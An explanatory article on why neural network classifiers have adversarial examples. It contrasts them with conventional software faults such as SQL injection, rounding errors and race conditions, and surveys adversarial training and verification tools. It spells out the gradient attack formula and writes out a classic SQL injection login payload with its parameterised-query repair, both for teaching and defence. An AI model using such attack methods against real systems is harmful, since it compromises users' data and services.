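# Why adversarial examples exist: the unsettled explanations, and how neural networks differ from conventional software

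## What an adversarial example is and what needs explaining

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) now gets it wrong. The classifiers at issue here are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers chosen by an automatic training procedure. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". Szegedy and colleagues randomly picked photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and added to each one a faint pattern computed to change the classification. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their figure "ostrich". The average distortion, over 64 images, was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from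 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

These networks are otherwise accurate, which makes their failures puzzling. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% under attack by small perturbations. Researchers have proposed explanations since 2013, but none is generally accepted, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* before offering their own. In conventional software, where programmers write the rules as explicit instructions, they usually find the instructions responsible for a fault, agree that they are the cause, and fix them.

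### How a classifier divides up images

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) noted in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*, that three collections of images recur in this research. MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels each, so every digit is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and a colour pixel takes three numbers (red, green and blue), so each picture takes 3,072. ImageNet holds millions of photographs, each of which takes 150,528 numbers at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers normally divide the stored values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

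Nobody knows how to write explicit rules that turn 3,072 numbers into the word "cat". *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) explains that machine learning avoids the need for such rules. A programmer chooses the general form of a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step. The last layer produces a probability for every class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

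Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For a batch of labelled images, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with another batch. This method, called gradient descent, sets the weights without anyone writing rules for recognising a cat.

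The trained network assigns a class to every point in the space, even though the vast majority of points look like static to a person. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot compare the result to a map with one region for each class. A decision boundary is the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Training only approximates the true boundaries between cats and dogs. An adversarial example exists wherever the learned boundary passes very close to an image but the true boundary does not.

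### How close is close

The small change added to an image is called the perturbation, written δ. Two common measures of its size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. If an image has four numbers and they change by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04.

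In an image made up of many numbers, the two measures allow quite different changes. Common limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The L-infinity limit allows all 3,072 numbers to change by eight brightness steps at once, which gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. The L2 limit allows a single number to change by half the full range, or all of them by a little over two brightness steps.

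With a permitted size ε, Salvatore and colleagues define a successful attack on an image x with correct class c* as a perturbation that satisfies two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here p(c | x+δ) is the probability that the network gives to class c, and the subscript p on the norm specifies how size is measured. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such perturbation exists. Since nobody can try every perturbation, researchers run the strongest attacks they know and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The true robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the measured figure but not higher.

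Neither norm measures what people notice. The limit ε is an imperfect substitute for the real requirement, which is that the true class stays the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255 to fool their best network. From this small test, they estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the images. So it is sometimes unclear whether an image within the limit is an adversarial example, though the ostrich images clearly are.

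### Following the gradient

During training, the gradient shows how to change the weights so that the error falls. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and ask the same question about the image. For each of the 3,072 numbers, would a slightly higher or a slightly lower value increase the error? The standard attack, projected gradient descent, asks this repeatedly. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, each step is

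$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where x^t is the image after t steps, y its correct class, θ the weights, L the loss and α the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every number moves by the same amount, up or down. The projection Π then takes any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit.

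For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of 8 brightness steps and moved 2 at a time. The attack starts from a random point within the permitted range, so a value that was 120 in the original might begin at 123. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. All the other values move at the same time, and the attack computes a fresh gradient after every step. (A cheaper attack that takes just one step dates from 2014.)

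To test whether the attack finds the worst perturbation available, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results are decent evidence but not proof, since an isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist within the permitted range.

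Adversarial training puts the attack to use. Its aim is to find weights that make the loss small even after the attacker has made it as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attack carries out the inner maximization, and training carries out the outer minimization. For each batch, the procedure perturbs the images to attack the current network, then trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels instead of on the originals. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

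Network size mattered a good deal. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same class for every image when trained adversarially. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each training image on the correct side has to bend much more than one that only separates the images, which can be simple, perhaps even flat. A small network may be unable to represent the more complicated boundary.

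### The first demonstrations

Spammers had been evading filters for years, and researchers were studying the problem formally by 2004. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference report from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation makes such attacks systematic.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. It altered a handwritten "3" until the classifier labelled it a "7", though a person could easily see the alterations. The paper's main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can add keywords to such a file but can hardly remove any without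 breaking it. Even so, adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past the linear classifier almost every time. Attackers without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real one had labelled.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these tests, partly because the search had stalled. Far from the decision boundary, the gradient was close to zero and gave no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, evasion became considerably more successful. A classifier can look robust simply because the attack was poor. This problem has recurred in the field, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

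Szegedy and colleagues worked with far smaller changes. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network assign a given image to a chosen wrong class, and they succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. In a small digit network, noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, while perturbations computed for that network, with a typical size of 0.058, made it misclassify every one.

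They also found that adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others, a property called transfer. To test it, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Perturbed test digits that always fooled the first network had only a weak effect on the second, causing an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a typical size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half as the first, got 98% of the enlarged examples wrong. Because the two halves had no images in common, the errors are hard to attribute to chance features of one training run.

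Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. There are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, yet a point picked at random has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, pockets might lie next to virtually every test image but almost never turn up in a test set.

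This explanation fits both the high accuracy on ordinary images and the harmlessness of random noise. But it doesn't explain why training should leave pockets behind, or why networks trained on different digits should have them in similar places, and Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how common the pockets were. They also calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a small change. Multiplied together, the limits come to about 790,000. Limits this large allow adversarial examples but don't establish that they exist, although small limits would have ruled them out.

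### The facts to be explained

Essentially all neural networks have adversarial examples, including those that process video or speech. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks on video classifiers and on speech recognisers, which can be made to transcribe a barely altered recording as any text the attacker chooses. Szegedy and colleagues also fooled linear classifiers, which have no intermediate layers, so an explanation that depends on some peculiarity of deep networks is harder to defend.

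The perturbations usually look like noise. When magnified, the pattern that makes a network label a photograph "ostrich" does not resemble an ostrich. This seems less true of adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues misled people with images made by attacking such a network, and they cite earlier work in which people were easier to fool when the attacked network had first been made robust.

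Adversarial examples do transfer between networks, but unevenly, and an explanation should ideally account for the unevenness too. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps, its accuracy was 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made for an independently trained copy and 86.0% on examples made for a copy with ordinary training, which is barely below its accuracy on untouched images.

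Adversarial training makes models more robust but less accurate on unperturbed images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up from 45.8% in 2017. It classified 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Some of that gap reflects differences in design, so it is fairer to compare models with the same architecture. Bunzel did this for all 30 ImageNet models, which were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than their ordinary counterparts.

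Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Each training step includes an attack, typically with ten steps of its own, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predicted from the trend across many smaller networks that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human performance on the same perturbed images. Reaching that level by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

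## SQL injection: a software fault with an agreed cause

Many websites keep their users' details in a database and control it with commands in the language SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a form on the site, and the database runs part of it as a command. As with adversarial examples, the attacker gets a wrong result from a working program by changing only its input.

### From symptom to repair

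Suppose a website stores names and passwords in a table called `users`. (A real site should store only a scrambled form of each password, but that makes no difference to the fault.) When a visitor logs in, the program builds a query by joining pieces of text. In the programming language Java, the line might be:

```java
String query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'";
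```

The programmer wrote the text inside the double quotation marks, while `name` and `password` stand for whatever the visitor types. If Ann enters `ann` and `rosebud`, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ann' AND password = 'rosebud'
```

The database returns Ann's row if both the name and the password match, and nothing otherwise. The program lets the visitor in if a row comes back.

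An attacker now enters `ann` as the name and `x' OR 'a'='a` as the password. The trick comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The query becomes:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ann' AND password = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the `x` ends the password early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if either its name is `ann` and its password is `x`, or a equals a. Since a always equals a, the database returns every row, and the program lets the attacker in.

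The fault is in the line of code that joins the text. It also causes trouble for honest visitors. If someone called O'Reilly entered their name, the apostrophe would end it after the O, and they would probably get an error message.

Stripping quotation marks from visitors' input would stop this attack, but it would misspell names such as O'Reilly and miss attacks that need no quotation marks. For example, if a program looks up accounts by number and adds the number to the query without quotes, the input `5 OR 1=1` will return every account. MITRE lists unquoted fields among several loopholes in this kind of filtering.

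The standard repair is a parameterised query, which OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security foundation, recommends as the first option:

```java
PreparedStatement statement = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?");
statement.setString(1, name);
statement.setString(2, password);
```

The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with question marks as placeholders, and the program supplies the visitor's text separately, so the command always consists of two comparisons joined by AND. Given the attacker's input, the database looks for a user whose password is the 12 characters `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

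A parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the visitor types, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the visitor's text plays no part in determining the command. It relies on the database software to keep commands and values apart, and it covers only values. OWASP notes that placeholders cannot stand for table names, column names or the sort order, which a program should choose from a fixed list. A parameterised query also won't stop an attacker who guesses Ann's password.

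### Four tests of an explanation

Security specialists agree on this account. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, blames the mixing of queries with user data and recommends parameterised queries. It notes that MySQL, a widely used database, has supported them since 2004. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the same cause and remedy, and contrasts SQL injection with a similar attack on language models.

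SQL injection still occurs, even though its cause is agreed. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers used it in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations, and GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists 28,436 cases. David C says that the fault is now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. It persists where programmers still write the faulty line, although its effect is well understood.

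The explanation of SQL injection passes four tests, which are also useful for judging explanations of adversarial examples:

1. It locates the cause, in this case the line that joins the visitor's text to the command.
2. Changing the cause changes the behaviour. If the programmer replaces that line and leaves everything else alone, the attack fails. If the old line goes back in, the attack works again.
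3. It yields a repair, because knowing what is wrong with the line tells the programmer what to write instead.
4. The repair covers unseen inputs as well as the attack that revealed the fault.

Stripping quotation marks changes the behaviour and stops the original attack, but it fails the test of unseen inputs. An explanation can be correct without passing every test. For example, geologists can explain earthquakes but can't prevent them. But if researchers remove a supposed cause and the behaviour stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong.

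### When reading the code is not enough

SQL injection is an easy case because the fault is in one line and the same input triggers it every time. Some other software faults are much harder to find, so conventional programs can't always be explained from their code.

Rounding can make a line of code give the wrong result even when its math is correct. Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a limited number of binary digits. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, so the stored value is slightly off.

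In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to the way the system converted its clock's count of tenths of a second into seconds. The result was too small by about one part in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million. After 100 hours (360,000 seconds), the error was about 0.34 seconds, and the radar was searching 687 metres from the right place.

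GAO examined the machine instructions responsible and checked the Army's correction, which reached the base the day after the attack. But the rounding error may not be the whole explanation. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* argues that tracking should not depend on absolute clock time. Two readings taken moments apart would be wrong by almost the same amount, so the error should nearly cancel when the program subtracts one from the other.

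In another kind of fault, a race condition, the result depends on the order in which two activities happen, so a program can run correctly millions of times and then fail on the same input. Cloudflare's *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) describes a race condition that took the internet infrastructure company's engineers weeks to find.

One of their programs, written in Go, crashed occasionally on machines with a certain type of processor. The engineers suspected some old error-handling code and removed it, and the crashes stopped. They later returned, and within a month there were up to 30 a day. The first repair had seemed to pass the test of changing the cause, but the improvement was apparently a coincidence. The engineers also read through the suspect code and found nothing.

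The breakthrough came from a recording of the program's memory at the moment of a crash. A running program keeps the working data of its current functions in an area called the stack, and a number called the stack pointer marks its place there. When a function finishes, the program adds the size of the function's data to the pointer. For some functions, that size was too large for a single addition instruction on this processor, so Go's compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) split the addition in two. Go also interrupts tasks that run for more than 10 milliseconds. If an interruption fell between the two additions, the pointer was only partly updated. Go's memory clean-up routine might then follow the pointer to meaningless data and crash.

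To check this, the engineers wrote a short program that called a large function repeatedly while running the clean-up routine continuously. It crashed within minutes. Go's developers then changed the compiler so that it prepares the full number first and moves the pointer in one instruction, which cannot be interrupted partway. This explanation passes all four tests, and the repair covers every program compiled with the corrected version of Go. However, knowing the cause did not allow the engineers to predict every crash. They still could not explain why their test program did not crash under the version of Go that they used in production, which also split the addition.

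Reading Cloudflare's source code would not have revealed the fault, because the source code was correct. The explanation involved the compiler's output, the processor's limits and the timing of interruptions. The engineers nearly missed it because they at first thought the crashes were too harmless to investigate. Companies presumably stop investigating many rare faults at that stage and seldom publish anything about them, so the published investigations probably make software look easier to explain than it is.

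Large systems can fail because of how their parts interact, even when each part works reasonably well alone. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Two copies of a program were updating the network addresses of a database service. One copy, running unusually slowly, overwrote a new address list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, leaving the service with no addresses.

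Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses in under three. By then, a separate system had lost contact with many of the servers it managed. It had so many connections to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers could not reliably start new virtual machines until the following afternoon. AWS could explain this collapse step by step, but the collapse depended on the number of servers and the length of the interruption, neither of which appears in the code.

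People can also agree on a software fault but disagree about how much it explains. In August 2003, a power cut hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had frozen, so operators did not notice that power lines were failing. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), it took about eight weeks to trace the freeze to a race condition in which two processes wrote to the same data at once. The manufacturer, GE Energy, sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

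But GE Energy (2004) rejected claims that its software had caused the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found that the utility's computer staff had received automatic warnings of server failures but had not told the control room. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The investigators could explain clearly why the alarms froze, but their explanation of the blackout depended partly on who should have acted differently.

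### What no program can decide

There is also a mathematical limit, known as the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. To prove this, suppose that such a checker exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

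Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved much more generally that no method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose the property is computing squares. For any program A and input, one can write a new program that takes a number, runs A on that input, and then returns the number's square. The new program computes squares exactly when A stops on that input. A method that could always tell whether a program computes squares would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For the same reason, no tool can decide for every program whether some input would make it send the database a command to delete a table.

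These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still understand a particular program. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Parameterised queries make such a method easy, because the programmer writes the command in a form that no input can alter. The theorems also matter less when a failure has already happened. Cloudflare's engineers only needed to find out why their program had crashed, not predict everything it might do.

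The theorems also don't explain why adversarial examples are hard to understand. An ordinary image classifier runs for a fixed number of steps and then stops, and only finitely many images lie within a given distance of a photograph. A computer could, in principle, try them all and determine whether any changes the classifier's answer. But if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images to try.

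## A small neural network read line by line

Anyone with a neural network's code and weights can recompute its output and check every step, so the common description of neural networks as black boxes is an overstatement. But researchers lack an explanation of why training produced weights that behave as they do. The difference between computing an output and explaining the weights is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

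### Nine numbers and one mistake

This network takes two inputs and assigns them to class A or class B:

```python
def classify(x1, x2):
    h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
    h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
    score = h1 - 2*h2 + 0.2
    return "A" if score > 0 else "B"
```

The network has two neurons, h1 and h2. Each adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then replaces a negative total with zero. This last step, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), is also used in many image networks. Counting the constants, the network has nine weights: 1, 1 and −1 for h1; 1, −1 and 0 for h2; and 1, −2 and 0.2 for the score. These were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not learned through training.

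Suppose the true class of the input (0.8, 0.7) is A, and stays A if either number changes by up to 0.15. For this input, h1 is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 and h2 is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the network correctly picks A.

Both neurons are above zero here, so the score simplifies to −x1 + 3·x2 − 0.8. Its gradient is −1 for x1 and 3 for x2. An attacker should therefore raise x1 and lower x2, and changing both by ε takes 4ε off the score:

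| Change to each input | Input | h1 | h2 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.05 | (0.85, 0.65) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | A |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.15 | (0.95, 0.55) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | B |

The input (0.95, 0.55) is an adversarial example. As the table shows, the two changes cancel in h1 but add up in h2, which has a weight of −2.

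The whole network can be put into words. It picks A unless x1 exceeds x2 by a margin of 0.1 plus half of any amount by which x1 + x2 exceeds 1. At (0.95, 0.55), the margin is 0.35 and x1 exceeds x2 by 0.4, so the network does not pick A.

Someone could also repair this mistake by hand. Changing the −2 to −1 raises the score at (0.95, 0.55) to 0.3, so the network classifies it as A. But the same edit changes the scores of other inputs. The score at (0.7, 0.45) rises from −0.15 to 0.1, which changes its classification from B to A. Whether that is an improvement depends on the input's true class, which the code doesn't specify.

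Unlike the faulty line in the SQL login program, which the programmer wrote for a purpose and could see had failed, a single weight in a trained network has no written purpose. It is there only because it helped to lower the error. Tracing the arithmetic shows where the mistake is and which changes would remove it, but gives little help in finding a repair that works for unseen inputs, which was the last of the four tests for explaining a software fault. To find such a repair, we would want to know what in the examples or the training procedure favoured −2 over −1, and why something similar happens in network after network.

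### Proving that no attack exists

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's answer for a given input. A failed attack is only weak evidence of this. The simplest way to get a certificate is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

If each input can change by up to 0.05, x1 lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and x2 between 0.65 and 0.75. So h1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and h2 between 0 and 0.2. The score is lowest when h1 is smallest and h2 largest, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2. Since this is above zero, the network assigns class A to every input in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

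At 0.1 the method fails. h1 can be as low as 0.3 and h2 as high as 0.3, so the lower bound is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.1, but the true minimum is 0.1, as in the third row of the table. The bound is too low because h1 reaches its minimum when x1 is 0.7 and h2 reaches its maximum when x1 is 0.9, and x1 can't be both. Interval bounds don't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs, so a failed certificate doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

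A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. At 0.1, x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Over that range, the bent graph of h2 never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so h2 is at most 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.075. The other neuron stays above zero throughout and needs no approximation. Putting both into the score gives

$$\text{score} \;\ge\; -0.5\,x_1 + 2.5\,x_2 - 0.95$$

which is smallest at (0.9, 0.6), where it equals 0.1. This certifies the input at 0.1. In a network with many layers, the gaps between the bent graphs and the straight lines add up, and the bounds can again become too loose to be useful.

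Exact solvers close the gaps by considering the two sides of each bend separately. If x1 is at most x2, then h2 is zero and the score is at least 0.6 within the permitted range. If x1 is larger, the score is −x1 + 3·x2 − 0.8, which is at least 0.1. These are the only two cases, so the true minimum is 0.1. But each neuron whose sign is uncertain doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

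Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of these cases. Their solver searches for an input that breaks the desired property, such as one in the permitted range with a score of zero or less. It starts from values that may violate some of the network's equations and corrects them one after another, splitting a neuron into two cases only after correcting it five times. If it runs out of possibilities, no input breaks the property. In their experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed in the worst case probably grows exponentially with the size of the network.

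The strongest current tools combine fast bounds with splitting. The best known, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the 2026 edition of an annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It computes straight-line bounds like the one above on a graphics processor and uses gradients to tighten them. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits a neuron into two cases and computes bounds for each, which are tighter because the neuron has no bend within either case. It repeats this until it has proved every case or run out of time.

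Randomised smoothing takes another route and treats the network as a sealed unit. The user adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, and its votes can't shift abruptly, because moving the input slightly hardly changes the mix of noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out in 2019 how far the input can safely move. With two classes, it is an L2 distance of

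$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of copies that get the winning answer. The function Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For the input (0.8, 0.7) and noise of 0.1, the network classifies about 94.3% of copies as A. That corresponds to 1.58 standard deviations, so R is 0.158. This is also the distance from the input to the original network's decision boundary, because the boundary is almost straight here. For a large network, users have to estimate p from a sample of perhaps 100,000 copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, which loses accuracy because it has to recognise noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs up to an L2 distance of 0.5.

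### How far verification reaches

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and together they were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. One property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 of the networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

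Much larger networks are now within reach for some problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 numbers. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, though each had fewer than 80,000 weights and the permitted change was a single brightness step. (The organisers of that test had removed the easy cases. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, proved all 200.)

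Certifying a few properties of a large network is also much easier than training one that can be certified on most images. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, supplied some of the best certifiable networks for CIFAR-10. With a permitted change of 2/255, one of them classified 83.54% of ordinary test images correctly and was certified on 66.04%. At 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.19% and 35.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best adversarially trained network reached 74% at 8/255, but this was measured by attacks rather than certification. A network's true accuracy under attack lies between the share of images a tool can certify and the share on which attacks have failed.

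That interval can be large. When Kaulen widened the first network, its accuracy on ordinary images rose to 85.37% but its certified accuracy fell to 60.28%. The wider network is not necessarily easier to attack, because more of its checks ran past the 1,000-second limit (14.33%, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one), and some of the images in those unfinished checks may be safe.

The tools are also programs and can have faults. To test them, the alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The team's own tool gave one incorrect answer on this test. Another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers across the contest that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, though two researchers had built it in two months by having an AI system, Claude Code, write the program.

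Rounding adds a subtler problem, as it did for the Patriot battery. Many tools analyse networks as if they computed with exact numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to a decision boundary may be classified differently depending on how the network is run. The organisers therefore fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, so the verdicts are repeatable but still depend on that version.

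### A certificate compared with a verified kernel

Verification needs a specification, a statement of the required behaviour precise enough to prove or refute. For the small network, the specification might require the score to be above zero whenever x1 is between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 is between 0.6 and 0.8. A person has to supply the ranges and the class. The proof shows only that the network meets the specification, which may itself be mistaken.

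One property that Katz and colleagues checked in the ACAS Xu networks was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their solver found violations in 35 networks, but on investigation the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they might recommend another turn even though the other aircraft is far away. The researchers learned something about the specification from these violations, which were not faults in the networks.

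Conventional software can have much broader guarantees. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof about seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls how other programs use memory and the processor. The proof showed that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, responds to every request from a program exactly as its specification requires. It assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, so a compiler fault like the one at Cloudflare could still have caused trouble.

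A robustness certificate covers far less. It applies only to one photograph and the images around it, so each new photograph needs its own certificate. If nobody has labelled the new photograph, the certificate establishes only that the network gives the same answer for all the nearby images, and that answer could be wrong. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* points out that defenders also have to choose the neighbourhood in advance. An attacker can look for a change outside that neighbourhood that people would disregard. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its numbers by far more than 8/255.

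To prove that a network recognises cats in general, a tool would need a specification of what counts as a cat, and nobody knows how to write those rules explicitly. Learning theory offers a different guarantee, a limit on how often a classifier will be wrong on new inputs of the same kind. But Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that good guarantees are unattainable for models as flexible as deep networks. Even a good guarantee would concern typical inputs, so it would not cover the untypical ones an attacker chooses.

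So the contrast with seL4 comes as much from the task as from the technology. Engineers could write specifications for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Some of its proofs cover whole regions of encounters rather than only inputs near a single example. The 2026 contest included small control networks whose safety conditions had to hold over the entire range of states considered, and three tools settled all 12 of those problems. Conversely, a spam filter made of handwritten rules has no specification of spam, so someone could prove that it applies its rules correctly but not that the rules catch spam.

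### What it means to understand a program

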